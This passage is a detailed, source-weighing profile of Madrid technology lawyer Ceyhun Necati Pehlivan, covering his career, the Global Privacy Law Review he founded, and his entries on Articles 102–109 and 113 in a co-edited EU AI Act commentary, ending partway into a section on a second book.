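# Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan: legal career and published work on privacy and the EU AI Act

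## Who is Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, and how did they become a technology lawyer?

Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan is a technology and data-protection lawyer who practises in Madrid. Readers of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, are most likely to know Pehlivan as an editor of *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary*, a reference book published in November 2024. Pehlivan edited it with two law professors, Nikolaus Forgó and Peggy Valcke. Pehlivan's career began with a student job in international arbitration, but most of it has been in privacy law.

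### The GDPR, the AI Act and legal commentaries

Most of Pehlivan's practice has concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law adopted in 2016 that has applied since May 2018. It governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground for using such data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. It must also keep the data secure and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which partly explains why multinationals hire lawyers for this work.

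The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its obligations apply in stages. It sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and permits high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, only under strict requirements. It also sets separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Like the GDPR, it is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state directly, without first being written into national law. An employer that screens applicants with an AI system has to comply with both laws, because it is also handling personal data.

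An article-by-article commentary is a legal reference book that goes through a law's provisions in order, explaining what the terms of each one mean, how its wording changed during the negotiations, how it fits with other laws, and how courts have interpreted it. Often a different author writes on each article. Lawyers and judges rarely read such a book from start to finish, and instead look up the provision they need. In November 2024 the courts had not yet had time to interpret the AI Act, so its first commentators had to work mainly from the text, its drafting history and related laws such as the GDPR.

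### Law in Geneva, finance in Madrid

Much of what is public about Pehlivan's early years comes from a profile by Wolters Kluwer, which publishes both the commentary and the Global Privacy Law Review, the journal Pehlivan founded. The profile dates from shortly before the journal's first issue in 2020. Pehlivan attended the Lycée Français Saint-Michel, a French school in Istanbul, and moved to Geneva at 17 to study law, already fluent in French. At the University of Geneva, Pehlivan earned an LL.B., the first degree in law, and then an LL.M., a master's. Pehlivan became interested in technology during these years and chose intellectual property (the law of patents, copyright and trade marks) for the master's electives. Pehlivan also earned a certificate in this period from the Duke-Geneva Institute in Transnational Law, a programme that Duke University's law school ran with the University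 of Geneva.

After the LL.M., Pehlivan moved to Madrid for six months but stayed, and took a second master's degree, in finance. Sources differ on which university awarded it. Pehlivan teaches at IE University in Madrid, whose faculty page, *Ceyhun Pehlivan*, lists a Master of Finance from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. So does *Ceyhun Pehlivan*, the profile on the website of Linklaters, the London-based law firm that Pehlivan joined in 2018. Wolters Kluwer lists the degree as being from the Complutense University.

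Carlos III is probably right. IE University and Linklaters also list separate postgraduate study at Complutense, which IE University identifies as a course in international tax and financial law, and a profile writer could easily have confused the two. The same writer dated the GDPR's adoption to May 2018, two years too late. IE University and Linklaters presumably both relied on Pehlivan's own CV, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, but a CV is still more reliable about a degree than a feature article.

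The two lists also include shorter courses: a funded diploma on the financial crisis at Harvard Law School's Institute for Global Law and Policy, and time as a visiting MBA student at the Birla Institute of Management Technology in India. Only the Linklaters list includes the University of Bologna. Neither list includes dates.

A Swiss law degree is not enough on its own to practise law in Spain. Linklaters mentions a "qualifying Spanish law degree" from the Ministry of Education, wording that fits the ministry's procedure for recognising foreign degrees as equivalent to Spanish ones. Pehlivan's contributor page at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists admission to the Bar in Spain. Neither source gives a year. Wolters Kluwer mentions the qualification alongside Pehlivan's start at the Madrid office of DLA Piper, an international law firm.

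### From arbitration clerk to technology lawyer

Pehlivan's first legal job came before that, during the master's studies in Geneva. According to IE University, Pehlivan was a paralegal in international litigation and dispute resolution at the Swiss firm Lenz & Staehelin from 2008 to 2010. Wolters Kluwer describes the job as junior clerk in international arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide disputes instead of a court. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither role is that of a qualified lawyer. In 2026, Indigo's *Tech boutique Cornerstone Counsel launches in Madrid* credited Pehlivan with 17 years of experience, which must include part of this period.

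Pehlivan then worked at DLA Piper from 2010 to 2016. IE University lists the position for all six years as associate (a qualified lawyer below partner) in intellectual property and technology, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Pehlivan started there as an intern while studying finance. An internship is the likelier start for someone new to the Spanish profession, and the CV entry may give only the later title. The work was exclusively in technology, mainly data protection and privacy, but also IT contracts. Pehlivan was already a technology specialist by 2016, eight years before the AI Act became law.

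### Philips and the GDPR deadline

In 2016 Pehlivan moved in-house to the Amsterdam headquarters of Philips, the health technology company, and stayed until 2018. Those years roughly match the period organisations had to prepare for the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016 with a compliance deadline of 25 May 2018.

According to Linklaters, Pehlivan led a programme to implement the GDPR and ePrivacy laws, which cover confidential communications, cookies and electronic marketing, across the Philips group worldwide. Linklaters does not list the steps, but in a large company such work usually means identifying what personal data each business holds and why, rewriting privacy notices and supplier contracts, and setting up procedures for handling breaches and requests from people to see their data. A maker of medical equipment such as Philips also holds data about patients' health, which the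 GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data.

Pehlivan also advised Philips on binding corporate rules, which let a multinational group transfer personal data between its companies. The GDPR restricts transfers out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) because a company could otherwise escape the law by sending the data elsewhere. Data can go to a country whose protections the European Commission has judged adequate, but transfers to other countries normally need a safeguard, often a standard contract with the recipient. A group with subsidiaries on several continents may need many of these contracts. Binding corporate rules replace them with a single internal code, which a data protection authority must first approve. Every participating company commits to the code, and the people whose data are involved can enforce it. The code covers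 only transfers within the group, not those to outside suppliers.

In this job, Pehlivan was also responsible for handling major cybersecurity incidents across the Philips group and managed the legal side of all of them, according to *Top 10 Spanish Cybersecurity Lawyers*, a ranking by the legal trade magazine Iberian Lawyer.

It is less clear how senior the post was. IE University gives the title as privacy and data security legal counsel, which on its face describes one lawyer in a department. Iberian Lawyer says Pehlivan was senior legal counsel in charge of the privacy and cybersecurity practice. Linklaters says Pehlivan was head of the data protection and privacy team, and Wolters Kluwer says Pehlivan was in charge of GDPR compliance for the entire group. These accounts need not contradict one another, because a company can give a counsel a team and a worldwide programme to run, and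 titles can change within two years. But none of the four comes from Philips. The global GDPR work is the best supported part, since Linklaters and Wolters Kluwer both describe it. The size of the team, if there was one, is unknown.

### Linklaters

Pehlivan joined the technology, media and telecommunications (TMT) group in Linklaters' Madrid office in 2018. Iberian Lawyer and the IAPP both list Pehlivan as a managing associate, a senior associate rank. Pehlivan was promoted with effect from 1 May 2023, apparently to counsel, a senior rank outside the partnership, because Legal Dealmaker's article on the promotion covered three Madrid lawyers, of whom only Begoña Martínez became a partner. Linklaters also listed Pehlivan, under TMT and intellectual property in Madrid, in its worldwide announcement of 41 new partners and 53 new counsel. DES's *Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan*, a speaker biography for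 a technology conference in June 2025, explicitly gives the title of counsel.

That biography and Indigo both list Pehlivan as head of the Madrid TMT and intellectual property practice, while Linklaters and IE University use the title co-head. Co-head is safer because it is the firm's own title. Legal 500, a directory of law firms, also names three heads for the TMT practice: José Giménez for public law and regulated sectors, Carmen Burgos for acquisitions and private equity, and Pehlivan for matters involving AI, financial technology and internet-connected devices.

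Linklaters lists six pieces of client work and names no client, as is common where a firm owes its clients confidentiality:

- a prominent professional services organisation, after a global cyber incident that led to regulatory and criminal investigations and to court proceedings;
- a global bank, on a large data analytics project;
- a digital health organisation, on its binding corporate rules and their renewal under the GDPR;
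- a Nasdaq-listed biopharmaceutical company, on an agreement with a European biomedical organisation to develop and commercialise a drug;
- a pharmaceutical company, on a contract for making, testing, packaging and supplying eye-care products;
- several of the world's largest companies, on data protection and information governance, including GDPR compliance programmes.

The third matter continues the Philips work almost directly. Multinationals that had binding corporate rules under the 1995 directive had to bring them into line with the GDPR, which replaced it. The two pharmaceutical contracts, by contrast, are commercial agreements in which privacy may have been a minor clause or no issue at all. They suggest that Pehlivan's time at a health company brought in clients from that sector for more than data protection, and Linklaters mentions Pehlivan's particular interest in healthcare.

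The other half of Pehlivan's practice was crisis work, such as the cyber incident. Pehlivan belonged to the firm's crisis team, which advised clients during investigations by data protection authorities and other regulators, and on the clients' own internal inquiries. Iberian Lawyer also reports that Pehlivan worked on a case it calls the largest cyber-attack in Mexico's history, again without naming the victim. No public account distinguishes Pehlivan's work on any of these matters from that of colleagues.

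None of the six mentions artificial intelligence by name. Linklaters mentions it only in a general description of the practice, as one of several technologies on which Pehlivan advised, along with financial technology, connected devices and online advertising. Legal Dealmaker's 2023 account is similar, with AI at the end of a list that includes blockchain and big data.

Legal directories rate Pehlivan well, though not at the top. Chambers ranks Pehlivan in Band 3 for data protection in Spain, on a scale where Band 1 is the highest. Best Lawyers has recognized Pehlivan since 2020 in privacy law, as well as in corporate law and mergers. Iberian Lawyer placed Pehlivan ninth of ten in cybersecurity. Legal 500 lists Pehlivan as a "Next Generation Partner", a category it defines as junior partners, although Pehlivan's rank was counsel.

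These rankings measure reputation more than results. Chambers and Legal 500 draw on law firms' submissions and on feedback from clients, many of whom the firms put forward. Best Lawyers surveys other lawyers. Iberian Lawyer's editors considered referrals between colleagues, years of experience, revenue, teaching, leadership and social media activity.

### Cornerstone Counsel

After nearly eight years at Linklaters, Pehlivan left to found Cornerstone Counsel, a small specialist firm in Madrid. Iberian Lawyer reported the launch on 28 April 2026, though the firm may have been legally founded somewhat earlier. In June 2026, IE University and Best Lawyers still listed Linklaters as Pehlivan's current firm.

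Cornerstone advises companies, start-ups and investors in Spain, Portugal and the United Kingdom on technology, digital law and commercial matters. Pehlivan had already worked with Linklaters' Lisbon office on cross-border cases. According to Indigo, the new firm focuses particularly on data protection, cybersecurity and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Data protection and cybersecurity had been Pehlivan's daily work since at least the Philips years. AI had earlier been one item in a list of technologies, but about a year and a half after the commentary came out, its regulation was one of the firm's main subjects.

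## What has Pehlivan done as an editor, teacher and writer on privacy law?

Pehlivan moved to Linklaters in 2018 and that year proposed a law journal on privacy around the world to Wolters Kluwer. Wolters Kluwer quotes Pehlivan calling the journal "my own baby". It became the Global Privacy Law Review, and much of Pehlivan's writing since has appeared in it.

### The Global Privacy Law Review

The publisher was advertising the journal by 2019, at 585 euros a year for the print edition. Wolters Kluwer (2020) formally announced it on 8 January 2020 and planned to launch it the following month. The first issue came out that year.

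It was a good time to start the journal, because the GDPR had applied for less than two years and California's Consumer Privacy Act had taken effect a week before the announcement. Japan also had a privacy law, and a multinational could easily be subject to all three. Wolters Kluwer named these laws, along with cybersecurity, as examples of what the journal would cover. It promised regular updates on such laws and a forum for debating controversial questions.

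The journal publishes full-length articles, opinion pieces, and shorter items that a practising lawyer can use quickly. Case notes explain one decision by a court or data protection authority. National and regional reports cover new laws and enforcement, and reviews cover recent books and other literature.

According to Wolters Kluwer's 2019 flyer *Global Privacy Law Review*, the editor-in-chief and experts on the editorial board peer-review every article before publication. The flyer does not mention outside referees, whom many academic journals use instead. By this description, Pehlivan had a direct say in what the journal accepted as well as in its themes. Wolters Kluwer still called it an academic peer-reviewed journal in its *Global Privacy Law Review (GPLR) Author Guidelines* (2023), and also welcomed work from related social sciences.

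According to the flyer, the first three issues would focus on new technologies (February 2020), the GDPR's second anniversary (June) and Japan (October). The first issue was to include a judge's article on the legal challenges of artificial intelligence and a professor's on AI, connected devices and autonomous robots, as well as articles on Brazil's data protection law and on consent to advertising on television. It was also to include a case note on *Google v CNIL*, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a search engine need not apply the "right to be forgotten" to its results worldwide.

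Guest editors took over some later issues, including one on Latin America in 2021 (*Guest Editors’ Notes*) and one on regulating the data economy in 2022 (*Guest Editor’s Note*). A 2023 issue opened with an editorial on *Key Privacy Concepts in the EU and Canada*. By 2024 the journal was also covering AI regulation. European Sources Online's *Global Privacy Law Review* lists Pehlivan's introduction to the AI Act and an article on police use of facial recognition, both from that year.

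Pehlivan is probably still editor-in-chief of Wolters Kluwer's *Global Privacy Law Review* in late 2026. The journal's page on the publisher's website gives Pehlivan that title, but the latest issue it shows is the first of 2025, for which Pehlivan wrote the editorial note. A more recent biography, which includes Cornerstone Counsel, appears on IE University's page for a May 2027 course, *Leading Legal Transformation*. It calls Pehlivan the founding editor-in-chief, but a founder can keep that title after stepping down.

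An editorial that appears to date from 2026 is stronger evidence. In it, Pehlivan introduces four contributions that he says share the theme of privacy as part of the "basic architecture of legal order". One article traces privacy in English and Scottish law back to Roman remedies for insult and to Thomas More's *Utopia*. It argues that privacy is much older than the digital age, although the modern American law on it developed partly in response to the camera. Pehlivan praises the article's attention to physical space, which writers on data protection often neglect. For example, a drone over a garden can intrude on the people below even if it records nothing.

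### Teaching and professional associations

Pehlivan began teaching at IE Law School, part of IE University, in 2019. The post is an adjunct professorship, which practitioners usually hold alongside their main job. Linklaters describes it as "full-time", which is hard to reconcile with Pehlivan jointly leading a practice group at the firm. Pehlivan has taught privacy, data protection and cybersecurity to undergraduates and postgraduates and, according to Indigo, has recently focused on artificial intelligence.

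IE University also lists Pehlivan as a professor at ISDE, a Spanish law and business school, from 2020, and as a lecturer at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland from 2022. At ISDE, Pehlivan taught on a master's in corporate and financial management. The St. Gallen course trains data protection officers, the independent advisers whom the GDPR requires public authorities and some companies to appoint. The GDPR also applies to businesses outside the EU, including Swiss ones, that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The biography for the 2027 course lists both posts as past, without end dates, and adds a current one at the Complutense University of Madrid.

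Indigo also describes Pehlivan as academic director at IE Law School, without naming a programme. IE University names Pehlivan as director of a four-day course for lawyers in 2027 on strategy, innovation and digital change. If Indigo meant this post, the role is narrower than the title suggests, since Pehlivan would be running an executive course rather than a department or a degree.

Pehlivan has also held posts in professional associations, most prominently the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals whose members work in companies, law firms and public bodies. Pehlivan chaired or co-chaired its Spanish chapter, and the IAPP lists Pehlivan as a member of its European Advisory Board for 2021–2022. In January 2021, Pehlivan spoke about EU privacy law before and after the GDPR at an online meeting of the IAPP's Istanbul chapter.

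Pehlivan was also a board member of the International Pharmaceutical & Medical Device Privacy Consortium (IPMPC), a group of privacy officers from drug and medical device companies. These companies have unusual data protection problems because, for example, they may collect health data for a clinical trial in a dozen countries and need to keep it for many years. Pehlivan also belonged to a GDPR working group at the National Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which health organisations share information about security threats. Linklaters gives no dates for either role, but both fit Pehlivan's time at Philips or soon afterwards.

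### From patents to blockchain

Pehlivan's earliest listed article is about patent law rather than privacy. "The Creation of a Single European Patent System: From Dream to (Almost) Reality" appeared in the *European Intellectual Property Review* in 2012, while Pehlivan was at DLA Piper. At that time, an inventor could file one application with the European Patent Office, but the patent it granted became a bundle of separate national patents. Each had its own renewal fees, and many needed a translation. If a competitor infringed the patent in four countries, the inventor might have to sue in all four.

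EU governments were then negotiating a single patent that would be valid in all participating countries, with a common court. They adopted the patent regulations in December 2012, but the system did not start until June 2023. Spain, where Pehlivan practises, has stayed out, largely because the patents are granted in English, French or German.

In 2016 Pehlivan contributed to two news items in *Computer Law & Security Review*, one on a cybersecurity agreement between the European Commission and industry, the other on proposed rules for Bitcoin and prepaid cards. According to the publisher's profile, Wolters Kluwer had already published Pehlivan's work before 2018. Wolters Kluwer did not publish either of these journals, so this must have been other work. Linklaters states that its list of Pehlivan's publications is a selection.

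Pehlivan returned to blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in an article written with Inés Isidro for the first issue of the new journal. The article also appeared in Spanish. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep copies of. New entries go into a block, and each block includes a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from that block's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so the other computers can detect the change and reject it. This lets strangers trust the record without a bank or public registry in charge.

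The same feature creates a problem under the GDPR. People have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in certain cases, to have their data erased, for example when an organisation no longer needs it. Bitcoin's blockchain does not contain names, but an account address can still be personal data if someone can link it to its owner. Nobody can simply delete one person's transactions. It is also hard to say whom that person should ask. The GDPR places most duties on a "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, but thousands of computers may maintain a public blockchain with no one in charge.

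In *Blockchain and Data Protection*, Pehlivan and Isidro conclude that blockchain is "not per se incompatible" with the GDPR, though some tensions remain. They acknowledge that European institutions and data protection authorities have suggested it may be inherently unable to comply, but argue that the analysis must generally go case by case because it first requires looking at how a particular system stores and uses personal data.

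A group of banks running a private blockchain can agree on who the controller is and how to handle corrections. A company can also keep names in an ordinary database and put only a hash on the blockchain. If it deletes the database entry, the hash remains, and whether the hash is still personal data depends on whether anyone can connect it to a person. There is no similarly easy solution for a public blockchain that contains readable personal data.

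The conclusion was sensible but not new. In *Blockchain & Data Protection … and Why They Are Not on a Collision Course* (2018), Lokke Moerel had already criticised other writers for treating Bitcoin's blockchain as if it represented all blockchains. Under a case-by-case test, companies also still had to work out whether their own systems passed. In September 2026 the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in its *Data Protection Update* (2026), was still reporting draft guidance on blockchain from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

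Pehlivan also wrote editorials for the other two issues of 2020. "Two-Year Anniversary of the GDPR: Where do we stand?" opened the June issue. The other editorial, *After the Banquet and Beyond*, is about Japan, and its title refers to a novel by Yukio Mishima. A politician who recognised himself in the novel sued, and in 1964 a Tokyo court ruled for him in the first Japanese judgment to recognise a right to privacy. The title of that issue's *Foreword* also includes the year 1964.

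Of the nine titles Linklaters lists, five appeared in Pehlivan's own journal, and three of those were editorials or forewords. An editor does not need another journal to accept such pieces, so they are better evidence of Pehlivan's interests than of what other scholars thought of the work. The patent article is the clearest exception.

### Views on technology and law before the AI Act

The publisher's profile also includes Pehlivan's opinions about technology. Pehlivan gave them shortly before the journal's launch, almost three years before ChatGPT was released, and may have changed some of them since.

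Pehlivan's main complaint was that law moves too slowly. Technologies change daily, while a legislature typically needs two to five years or more to pass a law. According to the profile, Pehlivan considered the GDPR an "excellent piece of legislation" but thought it was already technologically outdated when the EU adopted it in May 2018. That date is two years too late, but the real timetable supports Pehlivan's argument about speed, because more than six years passed between the Commission's proposal in January 2012 and the date companies had to comply.

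The GDPR was not necessarily outdated, because its drafters expected technology to change. They wrote in recital 15, part of the introduction explaining the law's purpose, that protection "should be technologically neutral". The law therefore regulates the use of personal data in general rather than particular machines. A company that tracks people with a technology unknown in 2012 still needs a legal ground for doing so. The article *Blockchain and the GDPR* also makes the point that organisations must comply whatever technology they use.

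Early experience with the GDPR supported its drafters. In its first review, in 2020, the European Commission found the law flexible enough for unforeseen uses such as pandemic contact-tracing apps and did not call for a revision, according to Marsh's *GDPR two years on continues to shape global privacy regulation*. Pehlivan's conclusion about blockchain is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the law was obsolete.

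But a law can cover a new technology and still be hard to apply to it. The rights to correction and erasure work best when someone can find the relevant record and change it. In a large language model, what the system learned from a person's data is spread across billions of numerical values, and there may be no single entry to delete. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, argues that the GDPR's core provisions on lawful use, accuracy and erasure are difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply to generative AI. Several speakers at a 2025 conference took a milder view and wanted to refine the law rather than rewrite it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025* (2025). The EU has since reopened the GDPR for amendment, which the Forum's *2026: A Year at the Crossroads* (2026) describes as a surprise. "Outdated" was too strong a word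 for the GDPR of 2018, but Pehlivan's underlying concern has held up better than the example used to support it.

Pehlivan also thought that legislators often do not understand the technology they regulate, and cited the questions members of the US Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in April 2018. Some of those questions were embarrassing, but a US hearing is weak evidence about the GDPR, which Commission officials drafted and the European Parliament and national governments then negotiated for four years.

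Pehlivan favoured "privacy by design" as a way to protect privacy without holding back innovation. This means building protection into a technology from the start of research and development. For example, an app might store location data only on the user's phone, so that the company never receives it. Privacy by design was already partly law, because Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. But Article 25 does not directly bind a manufacturer that only sells the technology to others. Pehlivan's version would go further because it applies from the research stage.

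Pehlivan called artificial intelligence "the new electricity" and wanted it regulated for two reasons. First, AI systems can reproduce the prejudices of the people who create them, which Pehlivan thought required strict legal remedies. Second, although AI still seemed an "open field" at the time, Pehlivan warned that large multinationals were investing so much that a few of them might come to monopolize it. Pehlivan also called for global norms, but accepted that law could do little about how AI might change human relationships. The AI Act later required developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, but left monopoly to competition law.

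## How did Pehlivan come to co-edit a commentary on the AI Act, and what did they write in it?

Pehlivan had been editing a journal for Wolters Kluwer for almost four years when the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. By the end of January 2025, Pehlivan had published an introduction to the law in that journal and co-edited two books on AI regulation for the same publisher, while practising at Linklaters.

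### From an article to two books

"The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: An Introduction" takes up twelve pages of the journal's first issue of 2024. When Pehlivan wrote it, politicians had settled the main points of the law, but officials were still working on the details and had not published the final wording. Pehlivan (2024) therefore relied on press releases and on reports about the deal, including "some non-public" ones. Drafts of the law were circulating among lawyers and journalists at the time, so Pehlivan did not necessarily have inside access. Pehlivan also mentioned a common prediction that the AI Act would become a model for other countries, as the GDPR had.

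The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and the commentary came out four months later, in November. That is little time for more than eighty people to write about 1,500 pages and for three editors to check them, so the contributors almost certainly started from earlier versions of the law. The second book, *AI Governance and Liability in Europe: A Primer*, followed in January 2025.

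No interview or announcement seems to explain who proposed the books. The University of Vienna's notice announcing the primer, *AI Governance and Liability in Europe* (2025), gives only the editors' names. The most likely explanation is Pehlivan's existing position at Wolters Kluwer, but this is an inference. Pehlivan may have proposed the commentary, as with the journal, but the publisher may equally have approached an editor it already knew.

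The order of names on the commentary could also mean that Pehlivan was the lead editor. Pehlivan comes first, although alphabetical order would put Forgó first, as in the University of Vienna's record of Forgó, Pehlivan and Valcke's *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*. But editors choose the order of their names for all sorts of reasons.

Nikolaus Forgó is a professor of technology law at the University of Vienna, where the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law lists the commentary among its publications. Peggy Valcke is a professor of law and technology at KU Leuven in Belgium. The commentary needed dozens of specialists at short notice, and two professors with research groups in the field could probably find them more easily than a lawyer in private practice.

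### The commentary and its rivals

In *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024), Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke assigned each of the law's 113 articles to one or more named authors. According to the publisher, these authors include judges, regulators, scholars and practising lawyers. The entries vary greatly in length. Els Kindt and Catherine Jasserand wrote nearly 90 pages on Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI. Guillaume Couneson wrote about five pages on Article 7, which covers how the European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses.

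One bookseller lists Pehlivan and colleagues' book at 1,512 pages, and another lists it at 1,468. The 44-page difference is probably the front matter, which is numbered separately in Roman numerals. The front matter includes forewords by Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act. Their involvement gave the book some standing with readers in Brussels, though neither was impartial, since the book is about a law they had worked on.

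The publisher calls the commentary the first book to combine the full text of the AI Act with an in-depth explanation of every article. It did come out before three other commentaries in English:

- Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, also went through the law article by article, but in 501 pages and with businesses seeking initial guidance among their intended readers.
- Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, arranged their 728 pages by theme, such as enforcement or the law's relationship with the GDPR.
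- Finck (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, wrote a commentary for Oxford University Press alone.

These later books do not show whether a commentary in German or another language came out before November 2024. Forgó and Lukas Feiler, who worked together on the 2025 book, had both worked on Pehlivan's 2024 book, where Feiler co-wrote the entry on definitions. The titles are so similar that a citation without the editors' names could refer to any of several books.

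Much of the public praise for Pehlivan's book comes from people with a stake in it. The publisher expected it to shape how courts interpret the law, and the University of Vienna's record repeats that description word for word. A French research group announced the book in Chair AI Regulation's *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary* because one of its fellows, Theodoros Karathanasis, had written an entry.

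### Articles 102 to 109: cars, aircraft, trains and ships

Pehlivan wrote the entries on nine articles, 102 to 109 and 113. His co-editors, Forgó and Valcke, are not named as authors of any entry. Other contributors wrote about the parts of the law that attract most attention, such as the banned practices, the high-risk categories, general-purpose models and fines.

Nine entries may also sound like more than it is, because eight of the articles do almost the same thing. Each one amends an older EU law on transport:

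| AI Act article | Law it amends | What that law covers |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 | Security at airports and on flights |
| 103 | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 | Tractors and other farm and forestry vehicles |
| 104 | Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 | Motorcycles, three-wheelers and quadricycles |
| 105 | Directive 2014/90/EU | Equipment on ships |
| 106 | Directive (EU) 2016/797 | Compatibility of railways across the EU |
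| 107 | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | Approval of cars, lorries, buses and trailers |
| 108 | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 | Civil aviation safety, including drones |
| 109 | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 | Vehicle safety and the protection of pedestrians and cyclists |

The AI Act needs these amendments because it treats regulated products in two ways. A company that builds high-risk AI into a medical device or a lift must comply directly with the AI Act, as well as with the older law on that product. Cars, aircraft, trains and ship equipment already have their own approval systems and authorities, and the EU did not want to add a second system. Most of the AI Act therefore does not apply to high-risk AI in these products.

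Articles 102 to 109 require the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules about AI under older transport laws. Those laws contain general rules and leave the Commission to write the technical detail in further legislation, known as delegated and implementing acts. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity.

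Article 108, on aviation, shows how this works. Suppose a manufacturer develops a camera system that uses machine learning to recognise a runway and guide an aircraft towards it. The system is a safety component, since people could die if it failed. If it were part of a lift, the manufacturer would have to follow the AI Act's rules on training data directly. Because it is part of an aircraft, the manufacturer instead needs approval under the aviation regulation and the Commission's detailed rules on airworthiness.

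*Article 108*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a paragraph to the aviation regulation's provision on those airworthiness rules. If the Commission later writes a rule on AI landing systems, it has to consider what the AI Act requires for training data. It might then require the manufacturer to test the system on images of runways in fog, at night and in snow. The manufacturer would have to meet that rule to get its ordinary aviation approval, and the aviation authorities would enforce it. Article 108 adds similar wording to five other provisions that together cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

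Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than applying it. The Commission can adapt the AI Act's requirements to aviation, but if it writes no new rules, Article 108 changes nothing for the manufacturer. Article 102 differs slightly because, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, it covers AI in aviation security equipment, which would include a baggage scanner, whether or not the AI is a safety component.

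The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 102 to 109 alone but changed related law. In aviation, the legislators concluded that Article 108 had missed some of the Commission's rule-making powers. They added Article 108's instruction to seven more provisions of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes, and called this a "technical correction". Article 108 itself lists only six of the thirteen provisions that now contain the instruction.

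The amendment also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the group of products that must comply with the AI Act directly. The European Parliament and Council instead required the Commission to add AI requirements to the existing machinery regulation and have them apply by 2 August 2028. Under Articles 102 to 109, by contrast, the Commission only has to consider the AI Act if it decides to write new rules for aircraft.

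### Article 113: when the law applies

Pehlivan's ninth entry is on Article 113, the last article of the AI Act, which sets the Act's timetable. It distinguishes between entry into force and application. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, twenty days after publication, companies did not yet have to do anything. The main date of application was two years later, with some provisions applying earlier and others later, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* show.

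The 2026 amendment changed several of these dates. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, gives the new ones:

| Rules | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions and banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, supervisory bodies and most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
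| Amendments to transport laws (Articles 102 to 109) | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the law | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The listed high-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Robot-assisted surgery is an example of AI in a regulated product. The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

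Under the original timetable, developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but Article 101, which lets the Commission fine them, did not apply until August 2026.

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on to comply were not ready, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started to apply. Companies that had planned around the original date therefore had to prepare without knowing whether the rules would apply on time.

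The new dates also affect which systems have to comply at all. Under Article 111, the subject of Adriana Winkelmeier and Christoph Korab's entry, high-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that a company can also keep selling new units of the same model under this exemption. A recruitment system that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design stays essentially the same. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the start. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

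Since July 2026 the transport amendments have required the Commission to consider the high-risk requirements when it writes rules for aircraft or cars, although those requirements will not bind any company directly before December 2027. The early start makes some sense, since technical rules for transport take a long time to write.

The 2024 commentary reproduces the law as the EU published it in July of that year, so the high-risk dates in its text of Article 113 are now sixteen months too early for listed uses and a year too early for products. Other entries are also out of date. For example, Article 4 originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding.

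At least two rival commentaries also predate the amendment. Feiler and colleagues published theirs in October 2025. Malgieri and colleagues published theirs in May 2026, two months before the legislators adopted the amendment, though their book comes with online updates.

### The primer and the withdrawn liability law

The second book, *AI Governance and Liability in Europe* (Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke, 2025), has two parts. The first part has seven chapters, which explain the AI Act and the rules around it. For example, Marc Rotenberg and Christabel Randolph cover international frameworks, and Boris Paal asks how developers can train AI on publicly available data without breaking the GDPR.

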